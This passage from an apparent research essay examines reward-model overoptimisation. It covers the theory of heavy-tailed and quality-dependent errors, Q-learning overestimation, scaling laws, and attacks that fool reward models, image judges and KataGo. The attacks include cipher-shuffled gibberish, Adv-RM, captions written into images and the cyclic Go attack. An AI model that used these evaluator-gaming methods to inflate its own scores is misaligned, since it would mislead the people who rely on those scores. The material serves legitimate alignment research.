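The effect of stronger optimisation depends on how often the evaluator makes very large errors. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding x eventually shrinks more slowly than any exponential as x grows. Many financial returns are heavy-tailed, unlike the normal distribution, which is light-tailed.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, ask whether a KL penalty protects against each sort of error. (Goodhart's law is the adage that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.) They write the proxy score as the gold score plus an error, and prove that if the error makes the proxy score heavy-tailed, some policies achieve an arbitrarily high average proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the original model. If the gold score is light-tailed, those policies are no better than the original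 model.

When scores have a heavy tail, a policy can raise its average score while staying close to the original policy by very rarely producing a hugely overrated answer. Suppose an answer from the original policy scores above x with probability 1/x³. Raising the chance of a score above 1,000 from one in a billion to one in a thousand adds about 1.5 to the average, with a KL divergence from the original policy of about 0.013 nats. Raising the chance of a score above 100,000 to one in ten thousand instead adds about 15, with a divergence of about 0.002 nats. This doesn't work with normally distributed scores, because shifting the average by m standard deviations requires a divergence of at least m²/2 nats, which is 50 nats for a shift of 10 standard deviations.

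Best-of-n can't reach these policies cheaply, since it makes no answer more than n times as probable as before, and the first policy multiplies some probabilities by a million. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) proves that, for a broad family of reward distributions, the proxy score under best-of-n can grow only about as fast as a power of log n. That limits the proxy score. It doesn't protect the gold score, as the results of Gui and colleagues show for gold scores with a fixed range:

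| Error added to the gold score | Average gold score of the winner as n grows |
|---|---|
| Normal, independent of quality | Rises towards the best possible |
| Laplace (exponential tails), independent of quality | Rises, then levels off |
| Heavy-tailed, independent of quality | Returns to that of a random answer |
| Normal, but widest for bad answers | Can end below that of a random answer |

The gold score can be slow to return to average as n grows. In simulations with n up to 512, Gui and colleagues saw it turn down for the heaviest tails, but not for one distribution where it must also return to average eventually. A gold score that is still rising at the largest n tested may therefore still fall at larger n.

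Kwa and colleagues tested whether two open reward models are heavy-tailed. They scored tens of thousands of random token sequences and chatbot answers, and also searched for high-scoring text with an algorithm designed for attacks. The scores mostly looked normally distributed, with one ambiguous case. Using the search's best result 1% of the time would have raised the reward by less than 0.03 while adding about 13 nats of KL divergence. They point out that they could not search the whole space, and a stronger search, such as a trained attacker, might do better.

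Kwa and colleagues also prove that when errors are light-tailed and independent of quality, the gold score can rise without limit. Yet earlier experiments with reward models had found gold scores that fall. Kwa and colleagues think the most likely reason is that the errors depend on quality, and they give an example. Let the gold score be standard normal. Middling answers, those within 1 of the average, get an error with a standard deviation of 2, and all other answers get no error. The errors average zero at every level of quality, so the proxy looks unbiased. But a proxy score of 6 could come from either an answer with a gold score of 6 or a middling answer with an error of about 6. The first is about a one-in-a-billion event, while errors that large occur in roughly one in 740 middling answers. The highest proxy scores therefore go to middling answers, and the gold score drifts back to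 average.

I find the dependence story more convincing than the tails alone, since it needs no exotic distribution.

### Low average error and high regret

Developers usually check a reward model on answers like those it was trained on. A low error in this check does not guarantee low regret, which is the gap between the best gold score available and the gold score of the policy that the evaluator selects. If an answer has probability p in the test data, an error of size E on that answer adds only p × E to the average error. An evaluator with an average error of 0.01 could therefore be wrong by 100 about an answer that turns up once in 10,000 times, and a policy trained against the evaluator might give that answer every time.

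*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) gives an example with three possible answers. Two are common, with a probability of 0.49 each, and have acceptabilities of 0.9 and 0.6. The third has a probability of 0.02 and an acceptability of 0.4. The reward is 0.6 times the acceptability plus 0.4 times a spurious score. If the spurious score is 1 for the rare answer and 0 for the others, the rewards are 0.54, 0.36 and 0.64, so the worst answer gets the highest reward. Yet if pairs of different answers were drawn with these probabilities, the evaluator would still pick the better one about 92% of the time.

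We can now train a policy against this evaluator with the KL penalty described earlier, whose strength is β. The original model has an average acceptability of 0.74. With β at 0.1, the average rises to 0.82, because the policy mostly shifts from the second answer to the first. With β at 0.02, the policy gives the rare answer 86% of the probability, and the average drops to 0.47. The two cases use the same evaluator and differ only in the strength of the optimisation, which is greater when β is lower.

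Holding out test data does not remove the problem. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) constructs a model that is accurate, stable and calibrated, with randomised training data and separate data for the final evaluation. The model assumes that a treatment's benefit rises linearly with its level, so it recommends the maximum, where data are sparse and the real benefit is zero. The model's accuracy at other levels is little evidence of its accuracy at the level it recommends.

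### The same effect inside Q-learning

In the cases so far, people apply a finished evaluator. In Q-learning, a method of training an agent by reward, the selection happens while the evaluator is still learning, and the errors feed back into it. The algorithm estimates Q(s, a), the total future reward to expect after taking action a in state s. After each step it moves that estimate towards a target:

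R + γ × max over a′ of Q(s′, a′)

R is the reward just received, s′ is the new state, and γ is a discount factor below 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The curse comes from taking the maximum. If ten actions are equally good and their estimates have independent errors spread evenly between −1 and 1, the largest estimate is too high by 9/11 on average, or about 0.82. van Hasselt, Guez and Silver (2015), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Double Q-learning*, showed that overestimation occurs whatever the source of the errors. For m equally good actions whose errors sum to zero and have a mean square of C, the largest estimate is too high by at least √(C/(m − 1)).

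The inflated target then becomes part of the estimate for the previous state, which supplies the target for the state before that. If every value rose equally, the agent's choices would stay the same, but in practice the inflation is uneven, so it passes back wrong information about which states are better.

To see whether this happened at scale, van Hasselt and colleagues trained DQN, a neural-network version of Q-learning, on Atari games and compared its estimates with the rewards that the trained agents actually collected. The estimates were consistently too high, in some games vastly so, and in two of the worst cases the agent's score dropped when the overestimation began. Their fix, Double DQN, uses one set of parameters to choose the action with the highest estimated value and an older copy to estimate that action's value, so an overestimate in the first is less likely to recur in the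 second. This brought the estimates much closer to the real returns and improved the scores. However, the two copies are related, and *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025) describes the fix as partial.

Here, as with a Go program's value head, the game supplies the right answer, so the inflated estimates are misperceptions.

### A large model as the gold standard

A reward model can't be checked against a game score, and asking people to judge hundreds of thousands of optimised answers is expensive. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) therefore used a large reward model in place of human judges. This "gold" model had 6 billion parameters and labelled 100,000 pairs of answers, always preferring the one it scored higher. The researchers trained proxy models of between 3 million and 3 billion parameters on those labels. They then optimised a language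 model against each proxy, by best-of-n or by reinforcement learning, and measured how the gold model scored the resulting answers.

The gold score rose and then fell, while the proxy score kept rising. With d for the square root of the KL divergence from the original model, two formulas fitted the gold score:

Best-of-n: R(d) = d × (α − β × d)

Reinforcement learning: R(d) = d × (α − β × log d)

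Here α measures the initial gain, and β, which is unrelated to the strength of the KL penalty, measures how quickly it wears off. The best-of-n curve peaks at d = α/(2β). With invented values of α = 1 and β = 0.2, best-of-16 has d = 1.35 and gains 0.99. The peak is at d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples and gains 1.25, and by 60,000 samples the gain falls to 1.16. Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-n formula from data up to n = 1,000, and it then successfully predicted the results at n = 60,000.

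Larger reward models gave higher peaks, and the coefficients changed smoothly with size. In reinforcement learning, α could stay the same for all sizes while β shrank as the reward model grew. More training data also helped, but the proxies were barely better than chance below about 2,000 comparisons, and the effect of data followed no clean law. A larger language model gained less from optimisation because it performed better to begin with, but it overoptimised by about the same amount.

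In reinforcement learning, a KL penalty raised the proxy score that the policy could reach at a given divergence but did not measurably improve the gold score. Its effect was similar to stopping training early. Gao and colleagues warn that this result may depend on the training settings, and they ran most of their experiments without a penalty.

They also interpret the two coefficients. They connect α to the optimizer's curse, whose independent noise can make the gold score rise more slowly than the proxy score but, under their assumptions, cannot make the gold score fall. They attribute the fall, and β, mainly to answers unlike those in the training data. For example, if longer answers are always better in training, a proxy may keep rewarding length after extra length stops improving the answers.

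Overoptimisation also occurs without a separate reward model. In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) studied methods that train the language model directly on comparisons, so that its own probabilities serve as an implicit reward. They measured performance with GPT-4's judgements instead of a gold score, and again found that it rose and then fell. With loose KL constraints, it often peaked a quarter of the way through the first pass over the data. Penalising length did not prevent the decline, so the models cannot have been exploiting length alone.

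### How much optimisation the data can support

Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, took up the question that Gao and colleagues had left open, how the amount of comparison data affects the outcome. In their theory, the gold scores of possible answers are independent normal draws with standard deviation σ. The developer has M comparisons and a KL budget of K. No method of using them can gain more than

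σ × √(2 × min(K, log(1 + 2pM)))

where p is the fraction of all answers that are relevant to a given prompt. The first limit comes from how far the policy may move. The second comes from how many answers the developer knows anything about: M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, and the best of that many normal draws grows only as the square root of a logarithm.

Their experiment repeated the earlier design with a gold model of 70 billion parameters and proxies of 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion. They varied M from 600 to 300,000, used each proxy to select from up to 8,192 answers per prompt, and recorded the highest gold score reached as the number of answers increased. For the smallest proxy, the square root of log M explained 99.2% of the variation in that peak, compared with 80.3% for the square root of M and 57.1% for M itself. Log M explained 99.0%, too close to the square root of log M for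 the smallest proxy's data to distinguish them. With noisy labels, which changed about a third of the comparisons, the fits were looser, at 94.7% to 96.3%.

In practice, the KL budget now depends on the data. It should grow roughly as log(pM), so doubling the number of comparisons justifies only about 0.7 nats more. More data also raises the peak slowly, since the square root of log M rises by only 40% between 600 and 300,000 comparisons.

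The theory doesn't explain why the gold score falls beyond the peak, but one step in the proof suggests a possible reason. Aouad and colleagues consider an ideal proxy, which gives each answer its expected gold score given all the comparisons. Whatever a policy selects by that proxy, its expected gold score equals its expected proxy score. The optimiser's curse doesn't arise, because the ideal proxy's scores already include the shrinkage that Smith and Winkler recommend. Optimising past the limit then neither raises nor lowers the expected gold score. A decline therefore requires a proxy that is more confident than its data justify. The study is limited in that it used no human labels and reweighted or selected sampled answers without training a policy.

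### Pessimism

If the problem is overconfidence, an obvious remedy is to lower scores that rest on little evidence, which researchers call pessimism. It is hard to tell which scores those are, because a reward model outputs a single number with no margin of error.

Yu, Wu and Block (2026), in *From Curiosity to Caution*, estimated the margin with a second network. They trained it on ordinary answers to predict the reward model's internal activity at one layer. On familiar sorts of answer it predicts well, and on strange ones it predicts badly, so its error serves as a measure of strangeness. They subtracted a multiple of that error from the reward:

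pessimistic score = reward − λ × (prediction error)

A 3-billion-parameter language model then answered problems from three sets, with up to 512 tries per problem. The penalty network was trained only on answers to GSM8K, a set of school arithmetic problems. The table gives the best accuracy at any number of tries, followed by the accuracy at 512.

| Selection by | GSM8K | MATH-500 (harder mathematics) | BigBench-Hard (mixed reasoning) |
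|---|---|---|---|
| Reward alone | 79.3% → 71.5% | 11.5% → 8.5% | 17.3% → 1.7% |
| Reward with penalty | 82.6% → 81.1% | 12.3% → 10.1% | 18.5% → 11.0% |
| Penalty alone | 81.3% → 80.3% | 13.6% → 11.9% | 22.9% → 22.1% |

On arithmetic, the penalty removed most of the decline that Yu and colleagues saw with the reward alone. On the other two sets, ignoring the reward and choosing the most ordinary-looking answer beat any use of the evaluator. This result reflects how bad the evaluator was on those problems more than how well the penalty repaired it.

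In one of their examples, Sarah does 400 pounds of laundry, four times as much as David, and Raymond does half as much as Sarah. The problem asks for the difference between Raymond's laundry and David's, which is 100 pounds, because Raymond does 200 and David does 100. One response worked through the problem in numbered steps but took half of David's laundry instead of half of Sarah's, and arrived at 50. The reward model scored it at the 99.8th percentile of all responses and ranked it first among the 1,000 for that question. With the penalty, it fell to 996th. Yu and colleagues think the penalty caught it because it did not present the final answer in the required format. The penalty probably did not detect the arithmetic error, so it might have missed a wrong answer in the usual format or marked down a correct one in an unusual format.

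Gui and colleagues tested 65 combinations of task and reward model and found few such declines, all on coding tasks. On GSM8K, with four other reward models and up to 256 answers, they found no reliable decline when the reward models were given the question. The risk seems to depend heavily on the evaluator, so a developer would have to measure it for each one.

### What the gap between proxy and gold leaves open

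The reward model gave the laundry answer a very high score when it deserved a low one. The model may have failed to detect that the answer halved the wrong number, or some part of the network may have detected the error but the tidy numbered steps outweighed it. As with the tampered picture of the death cap, the score is consistent with either explanation, and so is the fall in accuracy as the number of tries grows.

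The scaling laws also can't distinguish errors of perception from errors of value, because they measure only the gap between proxy and gold scores. The coefficient β would look the same for a proxy that misestimated the accuracy of long answers and for one that estimated it correctly but gave length too much weight. Noise can likewise affect either how a network represents an answer or how it weighs the features it represents. Rafailov and colleagues list two standard explanations of overoptimisation, unfamiliar answers and spurious correlations, and each is compatible with both kinds of error.

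The proxy is trained to imitate the gold model, so its errors, taken as a whole, are by construction errors in predicting the gold model's output.

The gold model is also a stand-in, and Gao and colleagues note that their experiment leaves out any mismatch between the labels and what people really want. Their example is a simulated robot hand that learned from human feedback to look as if it were grasping a ball. A proxy that matched the human judges perfectly would show no gap between its scores and theirs, even though the hand was not grasping the ball.

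Changing the input is more informative than measuring the gap, and Gui and colleagues did this with one reward model on MATH-500. When they gave the model both the question and the answer, accuracy showed no reliable decline up to 256 candidate answers. When they gave it the answer alone, accuracy peaked at 4 candidates and then fell by about 6 percentage points. When they kept the question's place in the conversation but masked its text, the decline shrank to less than 1 point, which is within the margin of error. The model lacked the question both times, so missing information cannot be the whole cause of the larger decline. The unfamiliar layout seems to have disrupted how the network processed the answer, which looks more like an error of perception than one of value.

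## Deliberate searches for inputs that fool reward models

Gui and colleagues changed the layout of a reward model's input to see what its scores depended on. Other researchers have instead looked for the change that does the most damage, and some of the reward models that fail worst had ranked at the top of public benchmarks.

### Gibberish that outscores a good answer

The most extreme failures come from the scrambled-text attack by Zhang and colleagues. Their main target was Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, an open reward model that ranked first on RewardBench 2, a public test of how often reward models pick the better response. The attacker was an ordinary language model of about the same size, with access only to the target's scores.

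Language models read and write text as tokens, which are numbered word fragments. The attacker answers a question in ordinary language. A program then swaps each token for another using a fixed table, as in a simple cipher, and the target scores the resulting nonsense as an answer to the question. In one version of the attack, the program looks up the attacker's token numbers in the target's token list, where the same numbers stand for different fragments. In the other, the attacker and target share a token list, and the program shuffles it once at random.

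To train the attacker, Zhang and colleagues had it write eight answers to each question. The training algorithm measures how many standard deviations each answer's score is from the average of the eight. If the scores average −18 with a standard deviation of 2, an answer at −15 gets +1.5 and becomes more probable, while an answer at −20 gets −1 and becomes less probable. Because the table never changes, the attacker learns which sentences turn into high-scoring nonsense.

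Zhang and colleagues trained on 10,000 prompts from real users and tested on 100 other questions, with eight responses to each. They also attacked a second reward model, built on Qwen instead of Llama. A response "beats GPT-5" if it scores higher than GPT-5's answer to the same question.

| Text | Llama target: mean score | Llama target: beats GPT-5 | Qwen target: mean score | Qwen target: beats GPT-5 |
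|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's answers | 17.48 | – | 8.12 | – |
| Random tokens | −3.42 | 0% | −7.94 | 1% |
| Look-up attack | 33.64 | 97.6% | 16.86 | 97.9% |
| Shuffled-list attack | 43.78 | 100% | 14.81 | 92.9% |

One question asked for a five-sentence story about a girl and her dog. The attack on the Llama target produced repeated programming terms and scraps of several languages, with no story. This output scored 43.75, while GPT-5's story scored 30.63. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, the shuffled-list attack's average lead of 26 points over GPT-5 implies odds of more than 200 billion to one in favor of a judge preferring the gibberish.

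Being unlike the training data is not enough to earn a high score from the target. Random tokens scored far below GPT-5's answers, and shuffled text from the attacker before training scored even lower, with a mean of −18.15. The high scores belong to rare strings that only a search is likely to find, which fits the few extreme scores that Kwa and colleagues saw when they tried random tokens on two other reward models. A developer who tested the target on random nonsense would therefore conclude that it handles nonsense well.

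Dai's description of a value function that behaves randomly outside a familiar region therefore only partly fits. Most nonsense gets a low score, as it should. The right score for the attacker's gibberish is also clear, since any judge would reject it.

Zhang and colleagues also truncated the look-up attack's responses. The shortest pieces scored below zero on average, and every length they tried up to 1,792 tokens averaged less than GPT-5's 17.48. Between 1,792 tokens and the full 2,048, the mean jumped from about 7 to more than 30. The jump suggests that the score depends on a pattern across the whole text, because credit for separate fragments should have added up steadily. A decisive ending could also explain the jump, since truncation removes the end of the text.

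### Attacks in readable language

A person can spot gibberish at a glance. A fluent bad answer is harder to catch. It is also harder to search for, because the attacker needs some sign, apart from the target's score, that the answer is bad. Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, took that sign from a second reward model. Their method, Adv-RM, trains an attacker to maximise

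R₁ − λ × R₂

where R₁ is the target's score, R₂ is the second model's score, and λ is a weight of about 10. This applies only if the target scores the answer above the average for ordinary answers to the same prompt, and other answers earn less. An answer that scores 1 on the target and −2 on the second model earns 21, while an answer that scores 3 on both earns −27. The heavy weight turns out to be important. In an experiment with a gold reward model as the judge, the attack succeeded 93% of the time by a strict measure, but only 16% of the time when both models had equal weight.

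Bukharin and colleagues then attacked three leading reward models and asked four people to compare the attacker's answers with ordinary ones. The people judged the attack successful in 100% of the sampled cases for Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B, which gave high scores to answers that only repeated the prompt; 83% for Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward, which gave them to long answers with gibberish in the middle; and 79% for Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which gave them to answers without punctuation. When a large language model, Llama 405B, replaced the people as judge, the success rate against Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B-Reward dropped from 83% to 24%. Bukharin and colleagues note that the attacks may fool AI judges too.

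Attacks on one reward model hardly worked on the others. The errors they exploited therefore resemble the quirks of a single network that Nakkiran found in image classifiers more than the widely shared predictive features that Ilyas and colleagues found. But the method is bound to favour such quirks, because a feature that misled both reward models would raise R₂ as well as R₁, and the attacker is penalised for raising R₂. The method therefore misses mistakes that the two models share, as Bukharin and colleagues acknowledge.

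Their data also help show whether disagreement between reward models can identify answers whose scores are unreliable. The correlation between disagreement and the gold score was −0.70 among the attacker's answers, but only −0.05 among ordinary ones. Large disagreement is therefore a warning that an answer's scores may be unreliable, but small disagreement is little guide to its quality.

Pathmanathan and Huang (2025), in *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself*, use a method called REFORM to find both good answers that the target reward model underrates and bad answers that it overrates. To find underrated answers, they start with a language model trained on judges' comparisons to write what the judges prefer. At each step they take its most likely next tokens and choose among them mainly by how low a reward each gives the text so far. To find overrated answers, they train a language model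 on the same comparisons with the labels reversed, and steer it towards high rewards. Simpler methods, such as random edits, also found overrated bad answers but mostly failed to find underrated good ones. Underrating good answers is also harmful, because training steers a chatbot away from them.

### Words written into pictures

Developers also use learned evaluators to train image generators, and in an early case a generator fooled its evaluator without anyone planning an attack. Black, Janner and colleagues (2023), in *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, trained a generator to follow its prompts more closely. LLaVA, a vision-language model, described each picture in a sentence, and a second program measured how well the sentence matched the prompt. When the prompts asked for a certain number of animals, the generator learned to write the number into the picture instead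 of drawing that many. One example shows eight turtles under a garbled caption that roughly reads "six turtles", and LLaVA based its count on the caption.

In this evaluator, LLaVA writes a description in plain English and the second program assigns a value to it, so anyone can inspect the two steps separately. If the description contains six turtles, the second program is right to give it a high score for a prompt about six turtles. A description with eight would match the prompt less well. The error is therefore in the description, which makes this about as clear a case of misperception as a learned evaluator can provide.

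The same project produced a less clear case. Nearly all the pictures became more like cartoons during training, although the prompts didn't specify that style. Black and colleagues suggest that the generator's original training data may have shown animals on bicycles mostly as cartoons, or that LLaVA may recognise simple drawings more easily. If the second explanation is right, the generator was rewarded for making pictures that were easier to recognise, and LLaVA's descriptions could all have been accurate.

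Later work has found the same weaknesses in newer judges. *Fooling the LVLM Judges* (2025) tried edits such as text overlays, brightness changes, beauty filters and boxes drawn around objects, and found that they could inflate the scores of every judge it tested. *Understanding Reward Hacking in Text-to-Image Reinforcement Learning* (2026) examines judges of visual appeal and of how well a picture matches its prompt, and treats each as a partial measure that a generator can exploit.

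Unwanted text in generated images is still a problem in late 2026. *Post-Training Frontier Text-to-Image Models by Composing Preference and Rubric Rewards* (2026) reports that some reward models encourage garbled, unrequested text, and adds a separate check that penalises it. The generator also drifted towards photorealism, even when the prompt specified a cartoon. A single picture may not reveal that drift, so another check compares each new picture with one that the original generator made from the same prompt.

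### Which failures are misreadings?

Treated as predictions of a judge's verdict, all these scores were factually wrong. The cases still differ in whether the thing being rewarded was actually in the input.

The turtle picture did not match its description, because it had eight turtles and the description had six. The gibberish is probably a similar case. It contains no story or answer, and shorter pieces of it earned no partial credit, which is evidence against the network simply rewarding particular fragments. But the target has no readable description to check, so the network may have registered the text as nonsense and some other feature may have outweighed that. A harmful word that escapes detection because it is misspelled, one of Pathmanathan and Huang's tests, also looks like a misreading, in which the network misses something that is present.

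When a reward model overrates a verbose answer, by contrast, it has presumably registered the length correctly, but it gives credit for that length even when the extra sentences are padding. *The Image as Its Own Reward* (Mao, Chen and colleagues, 2025) reports that several image reward models favour oversaturated colours, which are also really present in the images. These errors look like misvaluation, because a more accurate description of the length or the colours would not change the score.

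As with the nonsense in numbered steps, the difference matters if an agent adopts the evaluator as its own values. Such an agent would be wrong about the turtles by its own standard, but not about the long answer. I wouldn't confidently put the answers without punctuation in either group, because nobody has shown what the network responds to in them.

### Training on the failures

In adversarial training, the developer finds inputs that fool the reward model, labels them correctly, retrains the model on them, and then attacks it again.

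Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the original comparisons, each with an ordinary answer as the winner and an attacker's answer as the loser. After two rounds of this, their attack no longer worked. Chatbots trained against the new reward model kept improving for two to three times as many steps before they began to exploit it. In the experiment with a gold reward model, the highest score rose only slightly, so the main gain was protection against the later decline. Adding more than about 1,000 pairs made the results worse, perhaps because the attacks were too similar. The procedure took three times as much computing as ordinary training.

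Pathmanathan and Huang corrected failures near only 5% of the original pairs. On one widely used set of comparisons about helpful and harmless answers, this increased the training data from 42,537 pairs to 46,790. The new reward model was generally more robust to padding, repetition and misspelling in the test answers, but slightly less robust to capital letters. Its accuracy on unaltered pairs fell from 63.3% to 62.7%. They do not claim that the model is robust in general, and they note that the method finds failures without explaining them.

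A defence against one attack may do little against another. Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, tested this by combining four kinds of adversarial training and then trying several attacks. In the first three attacks below, a program edits a rejected response for up to 512 steps and succeeds if the edited response outscores the one the judge chose. In the last attack, the program inserts an unrelated sentence into the chosen response and succeeds if the score rises at all. A failed attack counts as 512 steps in the averages.

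| Attack | Success rate, before → after training | Average steps, before → after |
|---|---|---|
| Typing errors and shuffled words | 93.3% → 62.7% | 98 → 276 |
| Token swaps chosen with the network's gradients | 95.3% → 64.7% | 94 → 272 |
| Plausible word swaps proposed by a language model | 99.3% → 97.0% | 49 → 83 |
| Unrelated sentence inserted | 2.33% → 0.03% | – |

The training made most attacks slower and some of them much less successful, and it lowered average accuracy on ordinary comparisons by 0.4 percentage points. Plausible word swaps still succeeded almost every time. Tamber and colleagues gave the attacks a large budget because smaller budgets make any defence look better than it is. They also trained chatbots with the hardened reward model. One was slightly better than its counterpart trained with the ordinary reward model. An AI judge preferred it in 46.3% of comparisons and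 the counterpart in 42.6%, with the rest tied.

Zhang and colleagues propose adversarial training as a next step, but none of this evidence shows whether it would stop the gibberish attack. Go programmers have tried it on their own networks, where the rules of the game at least determine the correct result.

### Who labels the strange inputs?

In image classification, the usual form of adversarial training looks for parameters θ that minimise

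E[max over δ in Δ of loss(θ, x + δ, y)]

Here x is a picture, y is its label, and δ is again the most damaging permitted change. The altered picture keeps the label y. This is reasonable if Δ contains only changes too slight for a person to notice, because a photograph of a dog with faint noise is still a photograph of a dog.

Methods for reward models need a substitute for that assumption. Bukharin and colleagues assume that an answer is bad if a second reward model gives it a very low score. Pathmanathan and Huang label answers mainly by which language model wrote them, and used two other AI models to check how often those labels were right. Mao and colleagues retrain an image reward model by treating reference pictures as good and the current generator's pictures as bad. Their reference pictures came from another image generator, so "good" partly means "made by that generator". Tamber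 and colleagues assume that a rejected response is still worse than the chosen one after it has been edited. That is safe for typing errors but less safe for plausible word swaps, since changing one number can correct a wrong sum. Some of the 97% counted as successes may therefore not be real errors by the reward model.

Wei Dai objects that these difficulties become much worse when a model has to learn how good an action or a situation is. Adversarial training requires a list of permitted attacks, but a powerful search through possible plans has no such limits. The training also requires correct labels for whatever the search finds, and a developer can't assume that a situation has the same value as a similar one that people have already judged. Asking people about each strange case would be slow and expensive, and their answers might be wrong anyway if human values have adversarial examples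 too. Dai suspects that adversarial training doesn't fix the underlying problem, and thinks we may first have to understand how philosophical questions get answered.

The objection is weak for the gibberish attack, because anyone can supply the label. It is stronger when judges disagree about a readable answer, and strongest when the evaluator constitutes an agent's own values. If the value of an alien situation is undefined, a developer who labels it is deciding what the agent will value.

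*Ironing Out the Squiggles* argues for optimism, drawing mostly on image classifiers. It describes a 2018 exchange between Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, two researchers who disagree about how hard it is to make AI safe. Yudkowsky expected that no realistic increase in computing power would rid networks trained by gradient descent of "weird squiggles", special inputs that break the intended labelling and that a powerful intelligence could find. Christiano thought that a large enough network with enough data would probably become robust through adversarial training.

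The essay's best evidence for Christiano's side is an experiment by Guy Gaziv, Michael Lee and James DiCarlo. They trained image classifiers to resist small changes and then searched for larger ones that still fooled them. They allowed changes of up to 30 on a scale where two ordinary photographs typically differ by about 130. The changes that fooled the classifiers also altered what people reported when they saw the pictures for up to 0.8 seconds, while random changes of the same size had no effect on people. After this training, the classifiers' remaining mistakes were much more like human ones.

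A reward model with that property would be a great improvement, because a chatbot could no longer get a high score with text that any judge would reject. It would still repeat the judges' mistakes. Gaziv and colleagues also had agreed categories and a measure of distance under which small changes rarely alter the right answer, and developers of reward models have neither. Inserting "not" into medical advice, for example, is a tiny change to the text that should change the score a great deal. One commenter on the essay argues that many important categories are like this, and gives the example of business plans, where a slight difference can determine whether a plan is profitable. The essay's defender replies that a correct answer still exists for each plan, and that failing to learn it is a limitation of the tools. That is a fair reply about profits, since they can eventually be checked in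 the accounts.

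## Attacks on Go programs and their value networks

A game of Go ends within a few hundred moves, and the rules then determine who has won. If an opponent can make the value head forecast the wrong winner, the forecast can be checked against the result without a judge.

### Groups, liberties and rings

In Go, two players take turns placing black and white stones on the crossing points of a board, usually 19 by 19. Stones of one colour connected along the lines form a group, and the empty points beside a group are its liberties. A player who fills the last liberty of an opposing group captures it and removes its stones. Players call a group dead if it can no longer escape capture. Either player may pass instead of placing a stone. Two passes in a row end the game, and the player who controls more of the board wins.

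Most groups are chains or branching shapes, but a cyclic group forms a ring around some of the opponent's stones. The opponent can capture it like any other group by filling its liberties. Such rings are rare in ordinary play, so a program that learns from games against itself encounters few of them in training.

### An opponent trained to beat one program

Wang and colleagues wanted an opponent that would beat KataGo by exploiting its weaknesses rather than by playing better Go. The adversary could run the frozen KataGo network on any position but could not read its parameters. It trained only on its own moves, because training on KataGo's moves as well would have taught it to imitate KataGo.

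They also changed the adversary's tree search. An ordinary search models the opponent as choosing moves the way the searcher does. The adversary's search instead sampled KataGo's replies from the move probabilities given by KataGo's own policy head. It could therefore find a plan that works against KataGo even if the plan would fail against most other players.

An adversary network with random parameters would lose almost every game to a strong opponent, so Wang and colleagues began training theirs against early, weak versions of KataGo. Whenever the adversary won often enough, they moved it on to a later version, and eventually they gave KataGo more and more search. They measure search in visits (passes down the search tree), and estimate that KataGo surpasses the best human players at around 128 visits per move.

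### Winning by passing

The first adversary claimed one corner and scattered stones over the rest of the board, where KataGo was far stronger. KataGo then passed, and the adversary ended the game by passing too. Under the computer rules used, an empty area counts for a player only if it borders no opposing stones. The adversary's corner counted, but its scattered stones kept most of KataGo's territory from counting. KataGo, playing without search, lost 1,047 of 1,048 games. Training this adversary took 0.13% of the compute used to train KataGo.

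Two human players would have agreed that the stray stones were dead and removed them, and KataGo would have won. Wang and colleagues nevertheless reject the explanation that KataGo was judging the game as people play it. Its network receives the rules in use as part of its input, those rules were at least as common as any others in its training, and the optional settings for human-style play were off.

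In a sample of 250 games, the value head always put KataGo's chance of winning above 99.5% after KataGo's last stone, and predicted a win by 134.5 points on average. KataGo won only three of those games and was typically one move away from losing by 86 points. Passing would have been sensible with a 134-point lead, just as packing the death cap was sensible at a 0.001 probability of poison. The adversary's much smaller network predicted the margin to within about 2 points, so networks of this kind can do the task. Wang and colleagues suspect that these games were too unlike the ones KataGo was trained on.

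A simple rule fixed this weakness. It stopped KataGo from passing until a pass could no longer change the result, and the adversary then lost every game. A little search also helped. At 8 visits per move the adversary's win rate fell to 15%, and at 32 the adversary could no longer exploit KataGo. But the rule created a new weakness. In some positions, whoever plays first in a corner loses stones there, so the right move is to pass. Another adversary learned to set up such positions, where the patched KataGo blundered because the rule forced it to play, not because it made a wrong prediction.

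### The cyclic attack

Wang and colleagues then trained a new adversary against the patched KataGo, which found the cyclic attack. In one typical game, KataGo's estimate of its chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. Around move 20, the adversary began a small group that looked dead by normal standards. KataGo placed stones around the group, and they gradually formed a ring. From move 74, the adversary slowly surrounded the ring from outside. Until move 189, KataGo could have saved the ring with a simple move and won by a huge margin. Wang and colleagues think that even a player with only a few months' experience might have found that move. KataGo did not play it, and after that it could no longer save the ring.

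| KataGo's visits per move | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 1,048 | 100% |
| 4,096 | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 1 million | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million | 50 | 72% |

The first two rows are for the patched KataGo and the last two for the original. With only 50 games, the true rate at ten million visits could be anywhere from about 58% to 84%. Even 58% would be remarkable, because that much search takes more than an hour per move on a powerful home computer.

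Training the adversary took 14% as much compute as training KataGo. Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, later revised this to 10% because they raised the estimate of KataGo's training compute. An earlier version of the adversary used only about half as much compute as the adversary above and won 94% of its games against KataGo at 4,096 visits.

The adversary is nevertheless a poor Go player. A novice on the team beat it, and after more than 2,300 games on a public server it ranked at about a novice's level. KataGo beats professionals, amateurs beat the adversary, and the adversary beats KataGo. This cycle of wins among different players does not make any one player's preferences cyclic, as a money pump requires.

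### What the value head got wrong

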